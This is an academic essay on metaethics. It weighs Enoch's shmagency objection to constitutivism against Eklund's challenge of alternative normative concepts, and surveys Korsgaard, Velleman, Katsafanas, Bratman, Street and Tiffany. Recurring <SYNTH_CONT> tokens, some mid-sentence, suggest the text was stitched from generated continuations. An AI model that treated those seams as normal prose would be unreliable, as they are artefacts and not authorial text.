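*A Critique of Dasgupta's Normative Argument* maintains that the argument wrongly supposes that people ought to care about P for its own sake. Realists would certainly reject that supposition. A decent person keeps off the dog's tail because she cares about the dog. For the realist, P isn't something else for her to care about, since for the action to have P is just for the dog's pain to matter. This answers anyone who finds it strange to be moved by a non-natural property, but it doesn't explain why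 the dog's pain should need such a property to matter.

### An islander with different concepts

Matti Eklund developed another challenge in his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. He grants realists all the normative truths they want, then asks them to imagine people who are guided by different ones. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of normative words from the use of other words. The role of "ought", for example, might be to settle deliberation and to support criticism of people who don't comply. Two concepts are conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role but pick out different properties. Eklund imagines a community that uses "ought\*", "right\*" and "reason\*" just as we use "ought", "right" and "reason", but to pick out different properties.

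Suppose an islander from this community sees a stranger drowning and could easily save him. The islander walks on, because what people ought\* to do depends only on the interests of their own community. We tell him that he ought to have helped and had a decisive reason to. He agrees, but adds, also truly, that he ought\* not to have helped and had a decisive reason\* to save his strength for the harvest. We say that people have reason to be guided by reasons rather than by reasons\*. He agrees again, but replies that people have reason\* to be guided by reasons\*. McPherson's *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of Eklund's book, describes a similar exchange with a Bad Guy who can match every criticism with one of his own, and calls the symmetry alarming.

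The islander concedes that he did what he ought not to have done, just as the shmagent concedes that he isn't an agent, and each then behaves as if the concession made no difference. Realists can't correct the islander by telling him that "ought" picks out an irreducibly normative property, because he can reply that "ought\*" picks out an irreducibly normative\* one.

The islander is also harder to dismiss than the shmagent. Silverstein argued that the shmagent can't have reasons because he can't act, and Ferrero argued that he can't seriously ask for them without being an agent. But the islander acts and deliberates as well as anyone. He also already accepts that he has a reason to be moral, so the realist can't answer him by supplying one. In these respects the islander is more of a threat to realists than the shmagent is to constitutivists.

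On the other hand, it is easier to doubt that the islander is possible. Not every alternative to "ought" is worrying. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, defines "ought+" as applying to whatever people ought to do, except helping someone across the street on a Thursday, and nobody needs to worry about that. Ought\* is worrying because people use it to decide what to do, but perhaps any concept with that role must pick out the same property as "ought". If so, the islander says something false when he says that he ought\* to walk on. Eklund regards this as the most promising reply for realists, but he doesn't see how a role in guiding action could determine what a word refers to. Prominent theories of reference give weight to other things, such as what causes people to use the word. He also thinks that if the role were specific enough to determine a single property, we could imagine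 people whose concepts had a slightly different role, and we would then wonder which role mattered.

*Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), another review of the book, recommends that realists rely instead on the inherent authority that normativity seems to people to have in guiding them. This might explain what makes a concept normative. But it is hard to see how it would settle the argument with the islander, because his reasons\* could seem to him to have the same authority.

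A realist might instead accept that ought\* is possible and say that our concepts are privileged. Eklund replies with a dilemma. If "privileged" is a normative term, perhaps meaning that we ought to use these concepts, then the islander's concepts are privileged\*. If it is a descriptive term, someone choosing between ought and ought\* still doesn't learn what she wants to know. Enoch's dilemma for constitutivists is much the same. McPherson thinks Eklund is too quick to dismiss one important version of the realist's reply, that ought is a genuinely normative property and ought\* isn't, which the book rejects in a single paragraph.

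### Whether Enoch needs reality to take sides

Eklund's challenge affects only some realists. Those he calls mere realists believe that there are objective truths about what people ought to do. They can accept that there are also objective truths about what people ought\* to do, without needing to say anything further. Ardent realists also believe that, in Eklund's words, "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting". Eklund suspects that there may be no further question about which concepts to use, and that the ardent realist is looking for something that doesn't exist.

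McPherson complains that Eklund doesn't identify any actual philosophers as ardent realists, but Enoch seems to be one. He wanted to vindicate taking morality seriously, and it would be a poor vindication if the nature of things supported the islander's way of life just as much. Enoch has also used a similar challenge against T. M. Scanlon, who believes in irreducible truths about reasons but thinks that they need no metaphysical support. As Eklund reports in *The Normative Pluriverse*, Enoch and McPherson have argued that Scanlon can't explain how reasons differ in any relevant way from "schmeasons", which are like reasons but favour different actions.

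Enoch presumably thinks that robust realists can do better than Scanlon, since they take the metaphysics of reasons more seriously. Eklund agrees that Scanlon has a problem but doubts that it is his alone, because alternatives to reasons may exist on any reasonable metaphysical view. Enoch's metaphysics does not seem to help, because if truths about reasons can be basic and independent of everyone's attitudes, truths about schmeasons apparently can be too. Enoch could say that only reasons have real authority, but he was supposed to explain why that is so.

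Justin Clarke-Doane, whose work Eklund discusses in the same article, compares ethics with mathematics. Some philosophers think that every coherent conception of sets is true of something. On this view, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is true of some set-like things and false of others, and it no longer seems important which of them are really the sets. Clarke-Doane supposes that ethics is similar, so that every consistent ethical theory is true of some properties. A woman might then know that she ought to lie and that she ought\* not to, but still have to decide whether to lie. He concludes that knowing the normative facts may not be enough to resolve deliberation. Eklund replies that this doesn't rule out her resolving it by doing what she ought to do, whatever other properties lying has.

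Eklund notes in his 2026 article that Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg favour treating the question of what to do as practical rather than factual. On this view, people answer it by making a decision, and no fact makes the decision correct. This would explain why a question seems to remain after all the normative facts are known. But it would disappoint Enoch, because being guided by reasons rather than reasons\* would then be a decision that no fact requires.

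### Replies to the doubter

The reply that worked fairly well against Dasgupta doesn't help with the islander. If we say that people obviously have most reason to do what they have most reason to do, he can say that they obviously have most reason\* to do what they have most reason\* to do. Both statements are trivial, and neither favours one set of concepts over the other.

The realist may stand firm and say that she cares about what people ought to do, that the islander ought to have saved the stranger, and that it doesn't matter what he ought\* to have done. Eklund calls a reaction like this dismissive, but it isn't irrational, because she is using the only normative concepts she has and nobody has given her a reason to use others. But constitutivists can likewise say that the standards of agency determine what reasons people have, whether or not the shmagent cares about those standards.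 If Enoch isn't satisfied with this answer to the shmagent, he shouldn't expect constitutivists to be satisfied with the realist's similar answer to the islander.

Realists can also say that they never promised to silence doubters. They claim that there are irreducibly normative truths, and this could be true even if they couldn't persuade someone who had stopped believing in reasons. Korsgaard observes that Clarke and Price couldn't prove that obligation was real, so they devoted themselves to rebutting sceptics. She thinks Thomas Nagel does much the same. She means this as a criticism, but few philosophical theories can do more, and nobody can prove even the existence of physical objects to a determined sceptic.

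Whether constitutivists can use these replies depends on what they have promised the doubter. Korsgaard can't easily say that she never promised to silence doubters, since she criticises realists for failing to answer the normative question and offers her own theory as an answer to it. But Paakkunainen claims only that agency could in principle ground authoritative reasons. A constitutivist who is content with that claim has promised the doubter no more than Enoch has.

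Constitutivists have a harder time than realists saying that the question is confused or already answered. They can say so once they have shown that what agency's standards favour is what people have reason to do. Until then, someone who asks why she should meet those standards isn't asking for a reason to do what she has most reason to do. Realists don't have to show anything similar, because they don't identify reasons with anything else.

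The islander challenges constitutivists too, but unlike robust realists, they can reply that whatever is constitutive of agency is true of him because he is an agent, even if he thinks in terms of reasons\*. If Velleman is right, for example, the islander also aims at self-understanding in everything he does. This would be a real difference between the standards of agency and their rivals, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's choice of words. But Eklund's dilemma implies that a descriptive difference doesn't settle which concepts to go by, and Enoch has argued that an aim can be universal without giving anyone a reason.

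In *Explaining Practical Normativity*, McPherson says that someone who does what is polite but wrong makes a mistake simpliciter, "or perhaps qua deliberator and actor". The second description would explain what the islander gets wrong without relying on our concepts, because he would be failing at something he is already doing. But a realist who adopted this explanation would come close to constitutivism.

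### Enoch's argument from deliberation

If realists can't say what gives normative truths their authority, they need another reason to believe in them. Enoch proposed one in his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), and developed it in *Taking Morality Seriously*, in response to a challenge from Gilbert Harman. The best explanation of why someone sees a rock is that there is a rock, but the best explanation of why she disapproves of killing may just be that her parents raised her to. If we don't need moral or other normative truths to explain anything, it seems extravagant to believe in them.

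In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, published in 2007, Enoch accepts that irreducibly normative truths aren't indispensable for explanation, but argues that they are indispensable for deliberation. His model is an argument in the philosophy of mathematics, that we should believe in numbers because science can't do without them. His own argument is roughly this:

1. If something is indispensable to a project that is itself indispensable, people are justified in believing in it.
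2. Deliberation is an indispensable project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So people are justified in believing in irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch calls a project indispensable if people can't rationally opt out of it. The third premise relies on what it is like to deliberate. A man taking one of two identical tins of soup from a shelf just picks, but when he wonders whether to leave his job to look after his father, he tries to find out which choice makes most sense, and he doesn't think that choosing will make it so. If he became convinced that there was nothing to find out, he could still pick, but he would find it hard to go on deliberating. Enoch also has to rule out more modest candidates, such as truths about what the man wants, before concluding that the truths the man is looking for are irreducibly normative.

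Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, argues that the analogy with explanation fails, so people can accept arguments from explanatory indispensability and reject Enoch's. McPherson and Plunkett describe Enoch as arguing that belief in robust realism is indispensable. But a belief can help someone deliberate even if it is false, whereas electrons can't explain the tracks in a cloud chamber unless they exist, and this difference seems especially damaging. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without believing that her choices are free in some very demanding sense, but it wouldn't follow that they are.

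Enoch's argument still attracts defenders. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, moves the argument from deliberation to inquiry. She argues that people are justified in believing in robustly real normative facts because they need this belief to be successful inquirers. She does this partly to avoid making justification depend too much on practical needs, and inquiry is more closely connected with truth than deciding about a job is. In *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, Enoch replies to Alan Baker and Mary Leng, who had compared his argument in detail with its mathematical model. He says that his argument doesn't require Quinean holism, the view that evidence confirms or disconfirms our theories only as a whole. Some versions of the mathematical argument do, so his premises are easier to accept, but this doesn't show that deliberation is a guide to what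 exists.

The third premise is also doubtful as a claim about people's beliefs. *A Menagerie of Duties?* argues that if normative judgements were beliefs about non-natural properties, people would tend to give up those judgements when they accepted evidence that there were no such properties, and that people don't do this. Someone who stopped believing in non-natural properties would still think she had a reason to keep off the dog's tail, and could still deliberate about whether to buy the dog. Enoch could say that she would be inconsistent, but he would need to show this without assuming his own account of reasons.

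O'Hagan objects that constitutivists can respect the practice of deliberation without robustly realist truths. In *Shmagents, Realism and Constitutivism About Rational Norms*, she denies that the experience of deliberating justifies belief in such truths. This is plausible. The man with the difficult father needs some answers to be better than others, and he needs to be able to get the answer wrong. Korsgaard's procedural realism allows for both, as does any constitutivist theory on which the standards of agency can favour an option that he doesn't want and hasn't thought of. Just as people could look for water before they knew what it was, he can apply the standards of agency without thinking of himself as doing so.

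Enoch can reply that the man wants to know what he really has reason to do, and that a constitutivist tells him only what is good as an exercise of agency. But this is the shmagency objection again. Whether constitutivists can give deliberators what they need, as O'Hagan claims, depends on whether that objection succeeds, so the argument from deliberation gives Enoch no independent way of showing that constitutivism is inadequate.

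Enoch's second premise, that deliberation isn't optional, should interest constitutivists, since he denies that inescapability alone gives agency's standards authority. The two claims are consistent, because he uses the premise to justify a belief and not to give a norm authority. But he has to explain why deliberation isn't optional. If people can't help deliberating, he is relying on the kind of fact that he finds unimpressive in Ferrero and Velleman. If they have reason not to stop, he is relying on a normative truth, which a doubter won't grant. Stroud's point about transcendental arguments also applies to him, because at most he shows that people who deliberate have to believe in normative truths, not that there are any.

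Even if the argument succeeds, it can't answer the normative question. The woman who may have to die for her neighbour would learn that she is justified in believing that some truths about reasons exist, but not whether or why his life gives her a reason to die.

### Are the two views level?

Neither constitutivists nor robust realists can satisfy every doubter. This is a problem for Korsgaard because she said that a theory of normativity should answer someone who asks why they must make a terrible sacrifice. If constitutivism fails her test, she can't defend it by pointing out that realism fails too. Constitutivists who never accepted the test can reasonably ask Enoch to apply it to his own view, and the islander example shows that his view would have trouble passing.

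Constitutivists claim that the nature of agency explains why people have reasons, and if it doesn't, their theory is false. Robust realists deny that anything explains the most basic truths about reasons, so their theory doesn't fail for lack of an explanation. Enoch can fairly demand more explanation from constitutivists because they claim more. He regards error theory, the view that all normative judgements are false, as the next best option after his own, so he would evidently rather say that nobody has any reasons than accept reasons with less authority than he thinks they must have.

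Realists set themselves an easier task than constitutivists do, but they believe in an additional kind of truth, have no account of its authority, and can't say why reality should favour reasons over reasons\*. If constitutivists could complete their explanation, they would have the better theory. Until then, the realist's difficulties are a good reply to anyone who treats the shmagency objection as an argument for realism, but they don't show that reasons come from agency.

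## Constitutivists who seek to explain norms rather than justify them

Korsgaard thought that a theory of normativity should satisfy someone who asks why she must make a terrible sacrifice. Most other constitutivists promise less, and it is tempting to see their modesty as a retreat from Enoch's objection. But some of them had chosen a smaller aim before 2006, and others who wrote later did not lower their aims at all. Constitutivists have tried to do at least four things:

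- give any doubter a reason to accept the authority of a norm;
- show that nobody can coherently state a doubt about the standards of agency;
- explain what makes a consideration a reason, whether or not the explanation satisfies a doubter;
- show what a person is committed to, given some concern that she happens to have.

A constitutivist can do one of these without the others. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house and wonders whether he has to. A philosopher might correctly explain why his promise gives him a reason to help and still not persuade him, just as a doctor can explain a fever to a patient who doesn't believe her. The philosopher might show that his doubt is incoherent without explaining why promises matter. Or she might point out that he wants to keep his friend, which gives him a motive to help but has no bearing on people who don't want friends.

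Ferrero acknowledged this variety in a note to his 2009 article. He called grounding unconditional norms one of constitutivism's most ambitious aims, but "by no means" its only one, and referred readers to Velleman.

### Korsgaard in 1996 and 2009

Korsgaard begins *The Sources of Normativity* by requiring a theory of normative concepts both to explain people's ethical practices and to justify them to the people who engage in them. She complains that most theories only explain these practices, and so can't help anyone who is struggling with what to do. Her own theory is meant to do both. In *Inescapability and Normativity*, Silverstein (2012) quotes the step at which Korsgaard moves from explanation to justification: "We find ourselves to be valuable. Therefore, of course, we are valuable."

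Korsgaard still aimed to establish the authority of normative principles after Enoch's objection. In a passage from her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, which Katsafanas quotes in *Constitutivism*, she says the only way to do this is to show that the principle is constitutive of something to which a person is committed, "something that she either is doing or has to do". She applies this to thought as well as action. In her view, the laws of logic govern people's thoughts because people who don't follow them aren't thinking.

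The formula seems too broad as it stands. The player who can't stop taking food from children is doing something that has constitutive rules, but those rules have no authority over her. Korsgaard could answer that the player isn't really committed to the game, because agency itself requires her to reject it. That answer would rule out the game only by assuming that the requirements of agency have the authority that the rules of the game lack.

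### Velleman before and after the objection

Two years before Enoch introduced the shmagent, Velleman (2004) discussed the question of whether to "get into or stay in the agency game" in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*. He thought that only people in the game could consider this question, since considering it means thinking about what to do. He added that reasons for acting apply to a person for as long as she is an agent, and aren't reasons to become or remain one. So Velleman had already denied that his theory needed a reason to be an agent, and his position can't have been a retreat from Enoch's objection.

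In the same replies, Velleman said his main purpose was to find a non-normative foundation for the norms of practical reasoning. Alfred Mele had complained that nobody had shown that action, like belief, has an aim that determines what counts as a reason. Velleman answered that he had tried to show it "by showing what it would explain". If action has a constitutive aim, he argued, we can understand how an agent, and not just the events inside her, brings something about. We can also understand how reasons depend for their influence on a person's motives, but not on motives she merely happens to have. And if that aim is self-understanding, we can see why the axioms of decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice, have force as norms. He said that none of this was a deductive proof.

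Some of Velleman's best evidence comes from ordinary conversation. A man asked why he is whistling may say that he's happy. A woman asked why she isn't having any wine may say that she doesn't drink. These are good justifications, but neither speaker names a goal that the action would help to achieve. Velleman thinks that both answers work by making the action intelligible, and that goals justify actions in the same way. His hypothesis therefore covers reasons that are hard to explain in terms of means and ends. One could reply that the man has only explained his whistling, not justified it, since nobody thought it needed justifying. That reply is less convincing when a man asked why he worries about someone's problems answers, "Because I'm his friend."

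Velleman also saw that explaining how people deliberate might not be enough to explain why they should deliberate that way. People whose noses swell near cats can't help it, but they don't have to approve of it, and Velleman asks why anyone should approve of a drive towards self-understanding that works in her unbidden. He first answers that nobody can step back from this drive altogether, because reflection requires it. He then concedes that this doesn't show that she must approve of the drive, or that it has "rational authority as opposed to brute motivational force". Enoch made a very similar point in 2011 about wanting to count floor tiles.

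To fill the gap, Velleman borrows an idea from Nishi Shah's work on belief. People's minds already regulate many of their thoughts for truth, and when people accept truth as a norm for those thoughts, they endorse this tendency and make it more consistent. Velleman suggests that people likewise adopt a norm of doing what makes sense, which endorses a process that already governs their actions. He thereby gives up the project of reducing the norms of belief to natural facts. But the new view mainly explains how people come to accept a norm. People can also accept bad norms, including ones that closely fit their natural tendencies, so we need a further explanation of why this norm is a good one.

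In *How We Get Along*, published in 2009, after the objection, Velleman holds that practical thoughts can be "objectively valid by being inescapable", which seems to claim more for inescapability than he had claimed in 2004. He also says that if someone asks whether we ought to have the aim of self-understanding, the question sounds to him "like a demand for self-understanding", and so it already presupposes the aim. He is modest about the content of the norms he expects to derive, which "favor morality without guaranteeing or requiring it", but a theorist can be modest about what the norms of agency require and still claim full authority for them.

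### Silverstein on what constitutivism can't do alone

Korsgaard and Velleman hoped to avoid the usual debates in metaethics. Korsgaard called the standard theories boring, and Velleman said that his own "may strike some philosophers as no metaethics at all". Silverstein argued in 2012 that they can't avoid these debates, because we can't draw conclusions about normativity from a commitment's being inescapable unless we also know what normative judgements are.

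He asks us to imagine a belief that agents can't escape. If everyone believed in astrology simply because they were agents, this would be no evidence for astrology, and might even make us suspect that we had been duped. He thinks an inescapable commitment is no better. Perhaps all agents are committed to respecting one another's humanity but are victims of a practical delusion, helplessly pursuing something they ought not to pursue. Constitutivists can show that all agents share a commitment, but people also want to know that it's the right one.

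One way to close the gap is to add expressivism, the view that normative judgements primarily express practical attitudes, such as plans, rather than describe the world. Suppose a woman wonders whether her humanity is really valuable. According to expressivists, she is wondering whether to value it. If Korsgaard is right about agency, she will always conclude that she should. She reasons from the premise that humanity is valuable, which she accepts whenever she thinks about what to do, and not from the premise that she can't help valuing humanity, which wouldn't settle her question. Someone observing her reasoning can notice that she can't help accepting the first premise, but can infer from this only what she will conclude.

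Another way is to add reductionism, here the view that facts about what people have reason to do just are facts about the structure of practical thought. An inescapable commitment could then be part of what makes a normative judgement true. But reductionists face G. E. Moore's open question argument. A woman can know exactly what follows from her own commitments and still seem to ask sensibly whether she ought to do it.

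Silverstein leaves explanation to a metaethical theory and uses constitutivism for justification, so it would be misleading to describe him as replacing justification with explanation. He thinks that once we know what people are doing when they ask normative questions, constitutivists can assure us that some answers will be available to everyone who asks. Mackie's doubt that there could be any objective values isn't a normative question, and the combined theory uses expressivism to address it.

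The expressivist version gives Korsgaard the best reply she could hope for to a doubter who is already an agent, because the only question he can still ask is one he will answer in her favour. But he will do so only if her derivation of the value of humanity works, and most philosophers doubt that it does. Silverstein suspects that Velleman can't use this version, because a person can aim at self-understanding without valuing it. The aim might govern all her thinking without ever leading her to judge that self-understanding is worth pursuing. Robust realists think expressivism is false, but they would need a separate argument against it, since the shmagency objection doesn't bear on what normative judgements express.

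### Explanation first

Smith wrote in 2015 that it would be a "grave mistake" to defend constitutivism by claiming that we are necessarily agents. His derivation links reasons to the desires of ideal agents, and that link would hold however easy it was to stop being an agent. His constitutivist papers came after Enoch's objection, but he originally built them on his 1994 analysis of reasons. He was therefore asking what reasons are before he turned to constitutivism and before Enoch objected to it.

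Paakkunainen, replying directly to Enoch, claims only that agency "can in principle ground authoritative reasons", not that it does. She doesn't promise to remove all doubt, but she also doesn't weaken what constitutivists say about the authority of these reasons.

Leffler makes explanation part of the definition of constitutivism. In *New Shmagency Worries*, he says that constitutivists explain norms by their role in making something an agent, an action or an attitude of a certain kind. Leffler (2019) begins his doctoral thesis with the question "Why be moral?" and says that constitutivists answer it with features of agency that explain why moral norms are normative for us. This focus on explanation doesn't remove the shmagency objection, and he argues that existing theories remain exposed to new versions of it.

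Enoch treated Connie Rosati's 2003 article on agency and the open question argument as a defence of constitutivism, and Ferrero also counted her among the constitutivists. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, *Agents and "Shmagents"* (2016) explains why the 2003 article does not defend constitutivism. Rosati says she never held the view, so her 2016 paper is not a retreat from it. Her denial also leaves Enoch with only one of his two main examples of a constitutivist who thinks that a genuine norm must leave no room for doubt.

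### Katsafanas's smaller claim

In his 2018 account, Katsafanas still defines constitutivism as a way of justifying some normative claims, by pointing out that anyone who acts is already committed to them. But he doesn't think constitutivists have to account for every norm in this way.

Katsafanas's own theory, set out in a 2013 book, attributes two aims to action. When people deliberate, they aim to do something they approve of and would still approve of if they learned more about what moves them. They also aim to meet and overcome challenges. He derives this second aim from the nature of drives, which seek a form of activity and then find objects for it. The aggressive drive, for example, seeks aggressive activity and will find something to be aggressive towards. Someone who climbs mountains for the sake of the climb wouldn't be satisfied if a helicopter put her on the summit.

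Katsafanas uses the aim of approval to respond to people who feel alienated from the aim of seeking challenges. Religious ascetics deplore desires for comfort and sex that they can't get rid of, and a more radical ascetic might deplore an aim present in everything she does. He argues that she can't coherently do this while approving of any of her actions. If the aim is among the causes of every action, and her approval has to survive knowledge of those causes, she must either accept the aim or deplore action as such.

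There seems to be a third possibility, which is to approve of an action without approving of every motive behind it. A man who knows that he visits his aunt partly out of vanity can approve of the visit without approving of the vanity, as long as he thinks the vanity doesn't spoil the visit. Katsafanas's argument may show that people can't treat the aim of seeking challenges as an objection to everything they do. It would take more to show that they must endorse the aim, and more still to show that it gives them reasons.

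Katsafanas relies on Success to get from aims to reasons. Some philosophers reject it because they think that a murderer's aims give him no reason to murder. They prefer a requirement either to take the means to an end or to give up the end. Katsafanas replies that this requirement would serve his argument equally well. An agent can't give up a constitutive aim while she acts, so she can meet the requirement only by taking the means. But the same reasoning would apply to any aim that a person couldn't give up. If an addict couldn't give up his craving, he would be rationally required to feed it, and many people would take this as a sign of a problem with the requirement.

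In a later paper, Silverstein says that the "whole point" of constitutivism is to find a foundation for all practical authority, so constitutivists can't assume that people have reason to pursue their aims. Katsafanas replies in *Constitutivism* that this disagreement is fundamental. Some philosophers believe we can always ask whether there is a reason to pursue an inescapable aim. Katsafanas sides with those who think the question is idle because there is no alternative to pursuing the aim, and he writes that "inescapability is the fundamental form of normativity".

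He then argues that even if constitutivists do have to assume that people should take the means to their ends, as philosophers who disagree with him think, this would not be a serious problem. If we could show that everyone who accepts this much is committed to regarding slavery and cruelty as wrong, ethics would be in a far better state than it is now. Constitutive aims would then be one source of reasons among others, alongside either reasons that depend on each person's desires, which is how Katsafanas understands his own view, or irreducibly normative truths. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, also argues that constitutivism is compatible with robust realism, and thinks that it suits norms for belief better than moral norms.

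Katsafanas is right that this would be a major achievement. But he doesn't claim to have derived the wrongness of slavery from agency. He thinks the principles he can derive help us compare ethical views and rule some out, without singling out one as correct. So a philosopher who grants the assumption about means and ends gets considerably less than the example suggests.

### Bratman's package and Street's constructivism

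In 2018 Ferrero used the name "restricted constitutivism" for theories that trace norms to a particular form of agency without claiming that those norms bind every possible agent. Human beings, for example, act over long periods and are prone to temptation. Norms that arise from these facts could apply to a person regardless of what she wanted, but they wouldn't apply to an agent who lived only for a moment or could not be tempted. Ferrero borrowed Kenneth Walden's phrase "contingently categorical" for such norms.

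His main example is Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People settle much of what they will do in advance, and planning has its own norms, such as that a person's plans should be consistent with one another. Bratman thinks the authority of these norms depends on a person having a reason to govern themselves, and that the nature of planning doesn't establish that anyone has this reason. He also doesn't claim that planning agency is the only kind of agency.

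The theory shows a sceptic how much she would have to give up. Suppose two sisters are building a boat together over several years, and one begins to doubt that her plans need to be consistent. Her plans allow her to divide the work with her sister and to rely in winter on what she decided in spring. According to Bratman, the capacity for planning underlies both acting with others and governing one's own life over time. If he is right, the sceptical sister can't reject the norms of planning one at a time, and has to either accept them all or give up planning, along with shared activity and a self-governed life.

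Ferrero calls this raising the stakes. It leaves the most radical sceptic unanswered, but he thinks most sceptics already care about something in the package and so are committed to the rest. He finds an earlier version of the idea in a 1997 paper by Peter Railton, nine years before Enoch's objection. So constitutivists did not start showing people what follows from their existing concerns only after the more ambitious project was in trouble.

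The package argument is better at showing why someone should be a planner than why she should meet the norms of planning on a particular day. If the sister makes two inconsistent plans for one Saturday and doesn't sort them out, she can still finish the boat. To criticise her for that Saturday, we need to assume that people who have reason to be planners also have reason to meet the norms of planning each time. This doesn't follow from the fact that they would lose a great deal if they never met them.

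Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is the limiting case. Street holds that the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view" (Street 2010, quoted in Schwartz and Velasco). In her example, Ann values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. She is mistaken, because it follows from what she values that she has a reason to buy one. On this view, the nature of valuing determines what follows from a person's values, but the values themselves are contingent, so no substantive reason need apply to everyone.

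Street makes modest claims about how far reasons extend, but she aims to explain what every normative truth consists in. A Kantian could adopt her account and add that all agents must value humanity. As Silverstein points out, it would then be true for every agent that humanity is valuable. Street's theory would supply the step from commitment to truth that Korsgaard's argument lacks. But the open question would still arise, since Ann can see that buying a calculator follows from her values and wonder whether she ought to spend her life counting grass.

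The table shows what each of these philosophers claims about authority and how each answers, or would have to answer, the question "Why be an agent?"

| Author | Claim about authority | Answer to "Why be an agent?" |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard (1996, 2009) | Norms have authority because they are constitutive of what people have to do | Nobody has the option of not acting |
| Velleman (2004, 2009) | Reasons get their force from an aim that agents can't put aside | Only agents can ask, and reasons for acting needn't include a reason to be one |
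| Silverstein (2012, 2015) | Inescapable commitments can justify norms if the right metaethical theory is true | Agency's own norm decides, and sometimes it tells a person to stop |
| Smith (2013 to 2024) | Reasons depend on what ideal agents desire | The derivation doesn't need an answer |
| Paakkunainen (2018) | Agency can in principle ground authoritative reasons | The question makes sense, but constitutivists don't need a reason to give |
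| Leffler (2019) | Features of agency are meant to explain why norms are normative | The question still threatens existing theories |
| Katsafanas (2013 onwards) | Inescapable aims are one source of reasons among others | The question is idle, because people who act have no alternative |
| Bratman (2013, 2018) | The norms of planning bind those with a reason to govern themselves | A reason to be a planner has to come from outside planning |
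| Street (2008, 2010) | Normative truths are whatever follows from a person's own values | It depends on what the person values |

### Whether the smaller ambition concedes Enoch's point

Enoch concluded in 2006 that constitutivism can't give a complete account of normativity. Bratman agrees about planning, since he says that the authority of planning norms depends on a reason from elsewhere. But he never offered a complete account, so this isn't a concession. Katsafanas's offer to philosophers who reject his view of inescapability does concede Enoch's conclusion, because it relies on a norm that he doesn't derive from agency. He would still claim that some reasons apply to everyone because of what action is. Enoch hasn't accepted that claim, because he doesn't think an aim gives people reasons just because everyone has it.

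Smith and Paakkunainen haven't made the same concession. They aim to explain how agency could ground reasons without a prior reason to be an agent, which Enoch says it can't do. They decline to argue with the doubter, which gives up a method of persuasion but doesn't weaken the claim they have to defend. In his 2011 restatement, Enoch asks why the standards of agency aren't as arbitrary as any other standards or desires. This is a request for an explanation, so constitutivists can't refuse it on the grounds that they only seek to explain norms.

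One can defend the smaller ambition of explaining norms by saying that it drops a demand no theory of normativity meets. This is correct if the demand is to persuade anyone who doubts, since robust realists can't persuade the islander who is guided by reasons\* either.

But part of Korsgaard's demand still applies. She rejected Mandeville's explanation of virtue because people who believed it would stop taking virtue seriously. People should be able to accept an explanation of what makes a consideration a reason and still treat that consideration as a reason. An explanation that fails this test might still be true, but it would show that people had been wrong to think they had the reason.

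Velleman's theory has some difficulty with this test. Suppose a woman is worried about a friend who has lost his job, and she gives their friendship as her reason. On Velleman's theory, the friendship counts as a reason because it makes her worrying intelligible to her. She may feel this is beside the point, since what matters is that her friend is in trouble. Velleman acknowledges that his idea of making sense "strikes many philosophers as quite irrelevant to correctness in action", and attributes this to a prejudice in favour of means-end reasoning. But the woman isn't thinking about means and ends. He could reply that she doesn't have to think about intelligibility when she thinks about her friend, any more than she has to think about light waves when she looks at him. This would be a good answer if she could learn the theory and still find her friend's trouble as important as before.

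Smith's theory does better on this test. He would tell her that her friendship gives her a reason because she would want to help if she were an ideal agent, and most people could believe this and go on helping. This explanation is easier to accept because "ideal" already suggests someone whose desires are worth taking seriously, but Smith still has to show that an ideal agent is ideal in that sense. Realists pass the test easily, since they say only that her friend's being in trouble counts in favour of helping him.

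## How much a conception of agency can require

Constitutivists who only want to explain norms still have to say which norms the nature of agency explains. Enoch doesn't press them on this, but Evan Tiffany did in 2012. He argued that they can use a single conception of agency to defend the authority of their norms or to give those norms interesting content, but not both.

### Thin agency and thick agency

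The claim that agency is hard to escape is most convincing if agency is thin, requiring only minimal features such as the ability to act for reasons, which anyone who wonders what to do already has. But constitutivists derive norms from thicker conceptions, on which an agent also governs herself by the categorical imperative, for example, or aims at self-understanding. Tiffany accuses them of equivocating by using "agency" in the thin sense to show that nobody can avoid it and in a thicker sense to derive norms from it.

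If constitutivists keep to one sense, they face a dilemma:

- If agency is thin, any being that deliberates will have it, but few norms follow from it.
- If agency is thick, more norms follow, perhaps including moral ones, but a being could deliberate without it and ask why it should be that kind of agent.

Imagine a merchant who plans well and reliably takes the means to her ends. She charters a ship in spring to sell wool in autumn, and changes the route when war breaks out. But she does not aim at self-constitution or self-understanding, even unconsciously. If she were merely indifferent to them, Korsgaard and Velleman could reply that she has these aims without knowing it.

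If the merchant is an agent, neither aim is constitutive of agency. The standards of agency would still rule out planning to be in two ports on the same day, and would still require her to hire a crew or give up the voyage, but they would allow her to carry slaves instead of wool. If she isn't an agent, Korsgaard can still derive the categorical imperative from agency, but the merchant isn't subject to it. She can read Korsgaard and ask why she should become an agent in that sense, and unlike Silverstein's squirrels and rocks, she seems to use reasons all the time.

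Constitutivists can also deny that the merchant is possible. Korsgaard would say that nobody can commit herself to a voyage without a principle that unifies her. Velleman might say that the merchant keeps to her plan in autumn only because she wants her conduct to make sense to her. If either is right, any agent with the thin features must also have the thick ones, just as a figure with three straight sides must have three angles. But constitutivists must prove this connection to escape the dilemma this way.

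Leffler thinks that Tiffany begs the question. Constitutivists offer theories of agency as such, so they don't accept that there is a weaker kind they could be confusing with a stronger one, and Tiffany needs to argue that there is. A thin description and a thick one can indeed fit the same thing, but Tiffany's charge can stand without a second kind of agency. When Ferrero argues that nobody can ask for reasons from outside agency, he shows at most that people can't escape whatever asking for reasons requires. A constitutivist who says that it requires self-constitution still has to explain why.

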